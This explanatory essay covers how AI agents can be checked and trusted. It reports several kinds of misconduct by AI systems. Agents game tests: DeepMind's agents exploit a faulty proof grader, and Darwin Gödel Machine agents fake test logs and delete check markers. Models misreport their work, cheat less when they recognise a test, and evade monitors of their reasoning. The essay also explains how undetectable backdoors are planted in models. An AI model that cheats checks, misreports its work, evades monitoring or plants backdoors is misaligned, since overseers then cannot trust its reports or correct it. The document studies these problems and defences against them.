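The names can confuse. As Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 explains, Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.

These are large improvements, but small rates still matter over a long job. Suppose an agent has trouble every week for eight weeks and writes a dishonest summary 4.6% of the time. If the summaries are independent, there is a 31% chance that at least one is dishonest. These rates can also exclude less blatant misreporting. According to Digital Applied, Mythos 5 was more likely to describe a real bug as a "design decision" than to flag it.

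*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside test in which Fable 5.2, a newer model, cheated about 10% of the time on tasks designed to tempt it. Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated about 30% of the time. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of the tasks. But when it did cheat, it claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the code did. The false claims were convincing enough that peralice first suspected a fault in the grading.

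On one task, peralice also told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and suspects that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5 when it does not recognise that it is being tested.

If that is right, a model can appear to become more honest just by getting better at recognising tests. Suppose it cheats 34% of the time in real use and 7% when it thinks someone is testing it. If it recognises half of the tests, its maker will measure a cheating rate of 20.5%. If a later version recognises nine tests in ten, the measured rate falls to 9.7%, although the rate in real use is still 34%.

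OpenAI has the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra often recognised its tests, and that Apollo did not consider the model's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

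There is also reason to expect the problem to return in new forms. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that almost no measure of success on a complex task is exactly right, and so predicts more reward hacking as companies train models harder. Progress between releases has also been uneven, according to one heavy user of OpenAI's models, who wrote in reply to Greenblatt that the models' overselling of their work fell with GPT-5.2, rose sharply with GPT-5.3, fell somewhat with GPT-5.4 and rose again with GPT-5.5.

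The published figures probably show that models misreport less when a grader can easily establish what happened. They provide little evidence about work that is hard to judge, because researchers can count false reports only if they know the truth. Greenblatt expected progress to differ between these two kinds of work. In April he gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks where experts often disagree. One reader suggested that some of these tasks become easier to judge with time. Nobody can judge a strategy memo on the day an AI writes it, but six months later its predictions have come true or failed, and companies could train models on the outcome.

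### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind that showed how agents behaved when they discovered that a check did not work. Six researchers gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean. The researchers wanted to study how the agents collaborated and had not planned to test for cheating.

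The agents could use a public bulletin board, private messages and a library of every proof the automatic grader had accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the grader would detect it. Only the grader enforced this rule.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 of the 71 problems, which ranged from simple exercises to open questions. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader. Other agents learned of it through the shared library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the grader had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved. Anyone who looked only at the final score would have seen 71 out of 71, although only 52% of the accepted solutions were sound.

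Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives the researchers' count of how the agents reacted:

| Reaction | Agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw | 9 |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5 |
| Refused and objected | 24 |
| Never learned of it | 62 |

Overall, 14% of the agents cheated, but most of the others never had the chance. Of the 38 that knew about the flaw, 14 (37%) cheated. This was a single run with copies of one model, so another run could turn out quite differently. Still, the copies behaved in opposite ways under the same ban on cheating, though each had its own mathematical persona, which may have contributed. Good behavior by one copy is therefore only limited evidence that another will behave well.

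The five agents that changed their minds had seen cheating succeed. Bad proofs were entering the library without any penalty, so the warning seemed unlikely to be enforced. A problem also disappeared from the list once the grader marked it as solved, so an agent working on a real proof could lose the problem to one that had put in a fraction of the effort, much as bad cars drive out good ones in Akerlof's used-car market.

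The agents that objected did what someone delegating work would want. One filed bug reports and stopped working in protest, another warned everyone on the public board, and some proposed fixes to the grader. But nobody was actively monitoring the channel for private complaints, so the reports did not stop the cheating. At the payment company, a second agent's warnings about the first one's code would also be useless if no one read them.

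Agents have also cheated together when they weren't in an experiment designed for collaboration. Clark reports that outside researchers found 18,000 posts written on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task was to look things up on the internet, and they used the wiki to ask one another for answers. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident.

### What written reasoning shows

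Some of DeepMind's agents explained their decisions in writing. The agent that stopped work in protest recorded its boycott in a research journal. Most current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can check it for sentences such as "this test keeps failing, so I will skip it".

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence because the model often needs it to do the work. The model produces each word in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before writing that word. For a longer calculation, such as a refund that passes through three currencies, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A monitor can then see some of the steps that led to the answer.

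A model doesn't need to write down all its reasoning. Deciding to leave a failing test out of its report may take so little reasoning that the model can do it in a single pass, without writing any of it down. Training usually rewards the final answer, not an accurate account of how the model reached it. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints about the right answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

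A reader of Greenblatt's post built a word game that produced something closer to overselling. The models playing it had to link pairs of words that appear together in common phrases, and another model scored them. The players learned to insist that their phrases were very common even when they were not. Their written reasoning usually did not mention this trick, so reading it would have revealed little about what they were doing.

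The evidence from inspection may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra could evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers told it to try. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages inside ordinary text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Transformer quotes OpenAI admitting that it would probably not catch Astra secretly doing worse than it could.

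Written reasoning is therefore better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. The head of engineering may learn from it that the agent loosened a test. But if she finds nothing suspicious, the agent may have behaved well, or it may have loosened a test without writing that down.

### Auditing a model from the inside

Interpretability researchers try to examine the activity inside a model, not just what it writes. One of their tools, a sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks this activity into thousands of features. Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as French text or flattery. An auditor can see which features are active when the model makes a choice, and can sometimes strengthen or weaken one to test whether the choice changes.

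In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a problem in a model without being told what it was. Researchers trained the model with a hidden objective: to do whatever it predicted the systems that score AI answers would reward, even when users would not want it. For example, it was trained on invented documents claiming that these systems reward chocolate in recipes, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. The model would not reveal its objective when asked. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with it.

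Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and they succeeded using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. One failure does not prove that such an audit is impossible, but a company that rents a model over the internet has the same limited access.

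*AuditBench*, published in 2026, extended the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not admit to. An AI investigator audited the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only questioned the model in varied ways. Some tools that worked well on their own helped little when the investigator had to decide when to use them and interpret their results. How easily the investigator found a hidden behaviour also depended greatly on how the researchers had trained it into the model.

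*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic now uses internal evidence when it assesses new models. An investigator with interpretability tools examines the record of each test conversation, and a judge scores the conversation from 1 to 10 for states such as the model treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the state to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 for test awareness in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

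The model's answers alone might not provide this information. However, cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, or in which direction. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might play along with a scenario it considers fictional. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much less to trust the other test results.

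An audit can reduce the need for trust without removing it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If an audit that catches three in four such objectives and never raises a false alarm finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.7%. That could be low enough for the payment software, but perhaps not for a system that could cause a catastrophe. The three-in-four figure also comes from only four teams in Anthropic's game. Nobody knows how often audits succeed on real models, because nobody knows which problems they missed.

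### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Better tools might raise that rate, but Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that inspection has limits if the party that trained the model is dishonest. A backdoor is a hidden way to make a model give a chosen answer. Suppose the payment company hires a firm to train a model that decides whether to block a suspicious payment. With a backdoor, the firm could get a fraudulent payment approved by slightly changing its details.

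One of their constructions works for any such model and uses a digital signature, which nobody can produce without a secret key. Let *h*(*x*) be the honest model's decision on payment *x*, with 1 for "block" and 0 for "allow". The firm delivers a different model, *h*′:

*h*′(*x*) = 1 − *h*(*x*) if the details of *x* contain a valid signature, and *h*(*x*) otherwise

The two models agree on every payment without a valid signature. A tester who can only submit payments and see the decisions would have to forge a signature to find a payment on which they differ. If random details have a 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> chance of containing a valid signature, a tester who tried a billion random payments per second for a billion years would have about a one in ten trillion chance of finding one. Cleverer methods do not help unless they break the signature scheme.

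An engineer who opened this model could find the part that checks signatures, but the paper's other main construction stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. In certain simple networks that start with a layer of random weights, the firm draws those weights from a specially designed distribution and then trains the network normally. Telling these weights apart from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. Leike warned reviewers about this trick with random numbers.

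If the usual assumptions of cryptography hold, the result rules out a general test that can reliably tell whether any finished model has a backdoor. Better interpretability tools cannot change this, because the result covers every method that runs in a reasonable time. An AI agent that trains a model for someone could in principle do what the dishonest firm does.

Someone has to plant such backdoors deliberately and with considerable skill; the theorem does not suggest that ordinary training creates them. Inspection can find cruder ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, identified poisoned language models from their weights. The version that withstands full inspection concerns much simpler networks than the language models that companies rent.

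The theorem also assumes that the customer sees only the finished model, so it does not rule out protecting her through checks on the training. If she supplies the random numbers and requires a proof that the firm used them and followed the agreed training procedure, the firm can no longer choose numbers that hide a backdoor. Interactive proofs could in principle show this, but proving every step of a large training run would be very expensive. She would also have to check the training data, since a proof of correct training does not show that the data was harmless.

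### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, later showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that customers can sometimes make a backdoor useless without knowing whether it exists. Their method relies on what people know about the right answers rather than on inspecting the model.

The simplest case is a rule in which the answer is proportional to the input. Suppose a model should charge 7 cents per item, but its trainer has made it return zero for an order of 500 items. The customer can avoid the error by picking a random number, say 123, and asking for the fees on 623 items and on 123 items. The model returns 4,361 and 861 cents, and the difference, 3,500 cents, is the correct fee for 500 items.

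The trainer cannot prepare for this without knowing the random number. If the numbers come from a range that wraps round like a clock face, each question on its own looks like a random order. If the model is wrong on at most 1% of such orders, each pair of questions gives a wrong fee at most 2% of the time. If the customer asks one pair for each of five independent random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong fee is below one in 10,000, even for an order the trainer targeted.

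Goldwasser and her colleagues extended the idea to polynomials and to some functions that depend mostly on a few simple patterns. The customer needs no access to the weights, so the method also works on a rented model whose maker keeps them secret. It can still work after an update, provided the new version is right on most inputs.

But the customer has to know that the right answers follow such a pattern, and for most delegated work she doesn't. For example, nobody can work out whether a payment is fraudulent by subtracting the decisions on two random payments. The method also assumes that the model is usually right, so it protects against rare planted errors but not against an agent that often claims to have finished when it hasn't.

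## What can be proved about a system that rewrites itself

Tests and audits can miss faults, and they cover only the version of a model that people examined. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, and sometimes every later version too. But no general method can determine for every program whether it is safe, and some researchers conclude that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe.

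### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property. This holds for any property of what programs do that some programs have and others don't.

Suppose a checker could correctly decide, for every program, whether it obeys the rule "never refund more than the customer paid". For any computation, we could write a program that runs it and issues an excessive refund if it finishes. This program obeys the rule exactly when the computation never finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given computation will finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that for every computation, because someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. The same argument works for other behavioural properties.

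*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers above 2, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody had proved or disproved the conjecture when the paper appeared in November 2026. Running the program for a million steps without incident does not show whether it is safe.

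How much a checker can establish depends on the rule. Pérez-Acle asks whether a single method could eventually confirm every program that breaks a rule, or every program that keeps it:

| Rule | Can it confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every safe program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never take a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
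| Any rule that covers only a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |

The last row is less helpful than it looks because, for some programs, a checker that is always right must do about as much work as running them for the whole period.

Despite Rice's theorem, people can still prove things about a particular program. For example, if the last step of a refund program pays out the smaller of what the customer asked for and what she originally paid, a one-line proof shows that no single refund exceeds the payment. A checker can also avoid the problem by sometimes returning "don't know". It will then reject some safe programs but never accept an unsafe one. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty came from adversarial programs, not typical ones.

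### Whether anyone can verify alignment

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem to show that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every system whether a safety property will survive the next self-modification. The paper concludes that people can certify a system's lasting safety only once it has stopped changing what it does. Having a second AI system supervise the first would not solve this, because the second system would be just as hard to verify.

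The conclusion goes further than the theorem. Suppose a payment company's refund agent rewrites its fraud rules every night but cannot alter the final step that caps each refund. One proof about that step covers every future version of the agent. Gumbau Mezquita regards such safeguards as a sacrifice, because the system can no longer rewrite itself freely. That restriction matters very little to the payment company, but it would matter much more for a system whose job is to redesign all of itself.

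*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Rice's theorem but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, so the paper proposes building systems from parts with proven properties. In one design, a judge program examines each output of a model and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system always satisfies the judge, however opaque the model is.

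Someone still has to write a judge that recognises harmful outputs, and recognising them is the hard part of much delegated work. The model must also finish its output before the judge can examine it. Developers can make a language model stop after a fixed number of words, but an agent runs the model in a loop, and the loop may need its own limit. A judge that approves each output separately may miss harm that several outputs cause together.

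Even when a check is possible in principle, it can take far too long. A model that reads 40-character messages, at eight bits per character, has 2<sup>320</sup> possible inputs, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that even a network only four units wide can be hard to verify if it runs in a loop. The difficulty grows with the number of steps, and if that number is unlimited, no algorithm can settle every case.

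*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses similar results to argue that general guarantees are unattainable, but concedes that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. None of these papers rules out running only programs that come with a proof.

### Code that comes with a proof

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee turned that policy into a working method called proof-carrying code. The customer publishes the rules that any program must obey. When a program arrives, her software reads it and works out a logical statement that, if true, guarantees the program obeys them. The supplier must attach a proof of that statement, and a small checker goes through the proof line by line. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits or the altered program still obeys the rules.

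Like a result tested with Freivalds' check, a proof can be verified even if it comes from an opaque agent that changed overnight. Finding proofs used to take experts a lot of time, but AI models can now write very long ones, such as Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The customer still has to choose the right rules. The cap in the refund program guarantees that no single refund exceeds the payment. But someone who paid $100 could ask for $60 twice and receive $120, and the program would still provably obey its rule.

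A system that rewrites itself could attach a proof to each new version. Proving that the new version obeys a fixed rule may be manageable, but proving that it is better than the old one is much harder.

### The Gödel machine

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. The proof uses an update that runs the gate on its own code. The update then gives a wrong answer if the gate accepts it and the right answer if the gate rejects it, so the gate is mistaken either way.

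A gate can avoid this problem by running every test on every update, if the updates and tests are limited in number. But its guarantee then covers only those tests. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of updates that each raise the test score while lowering true performance. In the payment software, for example, each update might fix one test payment and break two rare kinds of payment that no test includes.

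The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a stricter condition for accepting changes in 2003. His *Gödel Machines* describes a system that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The system starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, the known properties of its environment and its goal. It then searches for a proof that making a particular change now would serve the goal better than continuing to search. It can even replace the part that searches for proofs if it proves that this would help.

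The axioms and the proof are hard to obtain. Suppose the payment agent is to change how it learns from past fraud. To prove that the change is useful, it would need a mathematical description of how criminals will behave next year and of how its own network will respond to new data. Better AI theorem provers do not supply either description. Wu, Yin and colleagues note in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) that the original proposal allows for uncertainty, but that the model and proof it requires are hard to obtain for complex learning systems.

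They replace the proof with a statistical test. The system may adopt a change only if the new version beats the old one on fresh test cases by enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. Each attempt uses up part of a fixed allowance for error. If the whole allowance is 5%, attempt number *k* can have

5% / (*k*(*k* + 1))

The first attempted change is allowed a 2.5% chance of being wrongly accepted, the tenth is allowed about 0.045%, and these chances never add up to more than 5%. If the tests are valid, there is at most a 5% chance that the system ever adopts a change that isn't an improvement.

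Later attempts need more test cases. With the simplest test in the paper, a change that raises the average score by two percentage points needs about 51,000 cases to have an 80% chance of passing on the first attempt, and about 82,000 to have the same chance on the tenth. Skipping the stricter test lets bad changes through. In one set of 2,000 simulated runs, systems that adopted whatever looked better on eight quick comparisons made at least one useless or harmful change 76.5% of the time.

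The guarantee covers only the score people chose, and it holds only if the system cannot rewrite the tests, the gate or the record of the remaining allowance. Other systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, also use performance tests instead of proofs.

### The Löbian obstacle

Even with perfect axioms and unlimited time, a system that relies on proofs has trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

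The problem comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let *T* be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that includes ordinary arithmetic. Write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". Löb's theorem is:

If *T* proves (□*P* → *P*), then *T* proves *P*.

It may seem that *T* should always be able to prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true". But it can do this only for statements that it can prove anyway. The reason goes back to Kurt Gödel, who showed that a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent:

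1. Suppose *T* proves (□*P* → *P*). Add the assumption that *P* is false to make a larger theory.
2. The larger theory proves that *T* does not prove *P*, since otherwise *P* would be true.
3. If *T* does not prove *P*, then assuming that *P* is false leads to no contradiction. The larger theory has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the larger theory must be inconsistent. Assuming that *P* is false therefore leads to a contradiction in *T*, so *T* proves *P*.

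Suppose an agent, Anna, acts only when she has proved in *T* that an action is safe. She wants to hand over to Ben, a faster agent who follows the same rule and also uses *T*. She cannot list everything he will do, so she needs a general proof that all his actions will be safe.

Anna knows that Ben will take an action only if *T* proves it safe. To approve him, she must prove in *T*, the theory they share, that for every action he might take, if *T* proves the action safe, then it is safe. But by Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that all of those actions are safe, including any dangerous ones. If *T* is sound and some of the possible actions are dangerous, Anna cannot find such a proof, even though she may be right to trust Ben.

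She could check each of Ben's actions herself, but then she would gain little from his speed. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that if an agent could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. A self-improving agent therefore has to reason about its successor in general terms, which Fallenstein and Soares call Vingean reflection. They doubt that real AI systems would base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but consider agents that do the best formal model available for studying the question.

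### Ways around the obstacle

Anna can approve Ben if he uses a weaker theory than she does. Suppose theory 1 consists of theory 0 plus the axiom that everything theory 0 proves is true, and each later theory, up to theory 10, is built from the previous one in the same way. An agent that uses theory 10 can trust a successor that uses theory 9. But each generation can prove less than the last, and after ten handovers the agent uses theory 0, so the series has no weaker theory for its successor.

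Another option is to limit what successors may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests that a machine could be barred from rewriting certain parts of its code, or that the second agent could prove theorems without acting on them. If Ben could only prove theorems, Anna could check each proof before acting. She would still gain from his ability to find proofs, but every action would have to wait for her to check them.

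Changing the rules of reasoning can also help. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that three standard principles of knowledge and belief lead to Löb's theorem once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. One principle is that if an agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. The paper offers two alternative logics that avoid the obstacle, but any such logic must weaken at least one of the principles or limit what the agent can think about itself.

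Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle altogether. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, and sketches proofs that certain agents would never prefer to modify themselves. In the simplest case, the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in advance, so it has no reason to change later. Choosing every response in advance would take a calculation too large for any realistic system.

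A more realistic agent decides as it goes along, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, it might have to press a green or red button twice, without remembering its first choice. It earns $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will choose red now, even though pressing green both times would earn more. To rule out such problems, Demski and colleagues had to assume that the agent's own decisions are good. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and say that theorems of this kind are a long way from being useful as practical advice.

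People who oversee a series of AI systems can avoid much of this by requiring every version's proofs to pass the same outside checker. Nobody then has to prove in advance that later versions will reason correctly. People do have to trust the checker for other reasons, keep it out of the systems' reach and accept the extra work of using it every time. In Clymer's chain of handovers, by contrast, each system has to judge its successor well enough to stop checking most of the successor's work.

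*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities about what the agent will observe, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. An agent might solve the Löbian problem completely and still approve a bad successor because it was wrong about the world.

### A flaw that survives in clean code

A series of programs can also pass on a flaw that nobody can find by reading their code. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into the machine code computers run. An old version of a compiler usually translates the source code of the new one.

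Thompson changed a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it translated the program that logs users in. He also made it recognise its own source code and add both tricks to any new version of itself. He could then delete the tricks from the source code, so that anyone who read it would find nothing wrong, and the tampered compiler would still add them when it translated that code into a new compiler. Thompson concluded that reading source code cannot protect people from programs they did not write entirely themselves.

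*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a way to detect such tampering using a second compiler of unrelated origin. Suppose an engineer has a compiler's source code and a suspect machine-code version of it. She uses the second compiler to translate the source code. The result should do the same job as the suspect version, though its machine code will differ because the two compilers write machine code differently. She then translates the source code again, once with the result and once with the suspect version. If neither has been tampered with, they follow the same instructions and should produce identical files. If the files differ, she has a reason to investigate.

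The method works only if the compilers always give the same output for the same input. The second compiler can have faults or even contain other malicious code, as long as it does not add the same tricks. A match shows that the machine code corresponds to the source, but someone still has to read the source to see whether it is harmless.

### From compilers to models

Models that help train their successors could also pass on flaws. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studied this in coding agents that write new versions of themselves, and found that flaws were less certain to be passed on than in Thompson's compiler. Whether they were depended on how the agent improved itself and on its language model.

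Wheeler's method is hard to apply here because a model's behaviour has no source code that people can read. The closest equivalent is the full set of training inputs: the program, the data and the random numbers. Another team could repeat the training on separate equipment and compare the weights, but training large models is expensive, and small differences in how chips round numbers can change the result. Even a perfect match would show only that the weights came from those inputs. If the old model wrote some of the data, the flaw could be in the data.

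People could instead compare the behaviour of independently built models. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) recommends using several models to validate generated code, because hidden behaviour in a model's weights is harder to find than extra instructions in a compiler. But models without hidden flaws also disagree. If two models answer 5% of 10,000 questions differently, someone has to examine 500 differences. If a hidden flaw appears in only one question in a million, the 10,000 questions have about a 1% chance of including one that triggers it. Models trained on much of the same data may also share a flaw, in which case comparing their answers would not reveal it.

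The comparison works better on what the models produce. The head of engineering could have agents from two unrelated makers write the refund system separately, run both versions on the same payments, and investigate any refund where the versions differ. This would catch a flaw that only one agent introduced, if the payments include a case that reveals it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues combined several of these ideas into a research programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI systems to come with a guarantee, quantified where possible, based on three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

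For the payment software, the specification might be that no customer pays twice for the same order. Suppose the world model assumes that a bank confirms a payment within 30 seconds or not at all. The verifier could then prove that a program that waits 30 seconds before trying again never charges anyone twice. If a real bank confirms a payment after 40 seconds, the customer pays twice even though the proof contains no mistake.

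Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling such uncertainty with a cautious world model, which allows for more than is likely to happen. The company could assume that banks may reply at any time. The program would then need a different safeguard, such as a number on each payment that lets the bank recognize and ignore repeats. But the proof would then rest on the assumption that every bank handles those numbers correctly. The company can test that assumption, and may have good evidence for it, but cannot prove it by mathematics alone.

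A flawed world model can greatly weaken a guarantee. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall risk could then be as high as about 1%, and a better proof would not reduce it. The assumptions are easier to get right for a payment system than for an AI system that advises a government. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a complete model of the world, and say the detail needed depends on the specification and where people use the system.

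The hardest part of the programme is building world models that a system learns from experience and people can analyse formally. In 2026, researchers still regarded this as a goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents it as a vision, though it cites early results, such as learned models with measurable errors. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that cites 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a system is safe, because errors in what it observes, remembers or plans can still lead to unsafe decisions and persist through updates.

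*Foundation World Models* also proposes that agents detect when events differ from their models' predictions and correct those models. The payment program could stop charging cards whenever a bank did something the program's world model had ruled out, but some customers might already have paid twice by then.

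## What happens to tested behaviour when a system changes

Few AI agents come with proofs, so companies rely mostly on tests. How much of a test result still holds for a later version depends on what has changed.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required with test scores. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats these steps:

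1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many offspring are less likely.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to more.
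5. The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can edit code, even one that scored worse than its parent.

The language model stayed the same, and only the harness around it changed. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Current models score far higher, but the gains also carried over to another model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of problems with the harness that the system had developed using an older model, compared with 19% with the original harness.

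*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of a system it developed with the University of British Columbia, reports that some agents falsified evidence of testing. One agent wrote a log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. The model then read this log as part of its own record and treated the code as tested.

The researchers set the system to work on reducing invented tool use. They added a marker to the record whenever a tool really ran, so a marker in the model's own text showed that the model was imitating a tool instead of using it. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another scored 2 after only two changes to its code, because it had removed the markers despite an instruction to leave them alone. The check could then no longer detect invented tool use, since the model had no markers to copy. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the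 agents, and they saw more cheating of this kind when they did not hide it. They caught this case because the archive records every change.

### Later self-editing agents

Several successors choose their changes better or change more of themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a job (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Someone who delegates work to an agent like Live-SWE-Agent has no pause between versions in which to test it.

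The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the procedure it used to choose what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. Their system did about as well as its predecessor at coding and also improved at other work. Its accuracy at predicting whether conferences would accept research papers rose from 0% to 71%, although it started at zero partly because its answers were in the wrong format. What it learned about improving itself on two kinds of task also helped it on a third. The language models and the tests stayed fixed, and *Hyperagents* does not claim to show improvement that speeds itself up.

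Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, let an agent compare its failures across several tasks, or its attempt with that of an agent from another line of descent. By changing only the harness, they raised a small open model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. An agent's ability could therefore change greatly while its model's name stayed the same.

High scores are less convincing when an agent can edit the software that produces them. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used an AI auditor to search the published records of five systems for edits that made results invalid, such as one that overwrites the measured accuracy with 100%.

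| System | Rounds with a flagged edit | Flagged edits behind the best final agent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| AFlow, which edits workflows | 18.3% | 0.3 |
| ScientistOne, a research agent | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| ADAS, which designs agents | 84.6% | Not known |

These rates are based on flagged edits, which are not proven cheating. In a trial with planted edits, the auditor found 74.9% of the bad ones but also flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If a round contains ten harmless edits and the false alarms are independent, there is a 48% chance that at least one will be flagged. The definition also ignores intent, so it covers honest mistakes. This may be why Zhang and colleagues' own review of the Darwin Gödel Machine found no malicious behaviour. The more worrying result is that, in the two systems that ran longest, some flagged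 edits from the first ten rounds were still there after 80 to 100 rounds.

A record of every update is not enough to show that an agent has improved. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that the standard for accepting updates may have changed along with the agent. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes freezing a set of versions of the agent and scoring each with the old test, the new test and a protected test that the agent cannot edit. If the new test passes versions that the other two reject, the apparent improvement probably comes from the change in the test.

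### Agents that learn from use

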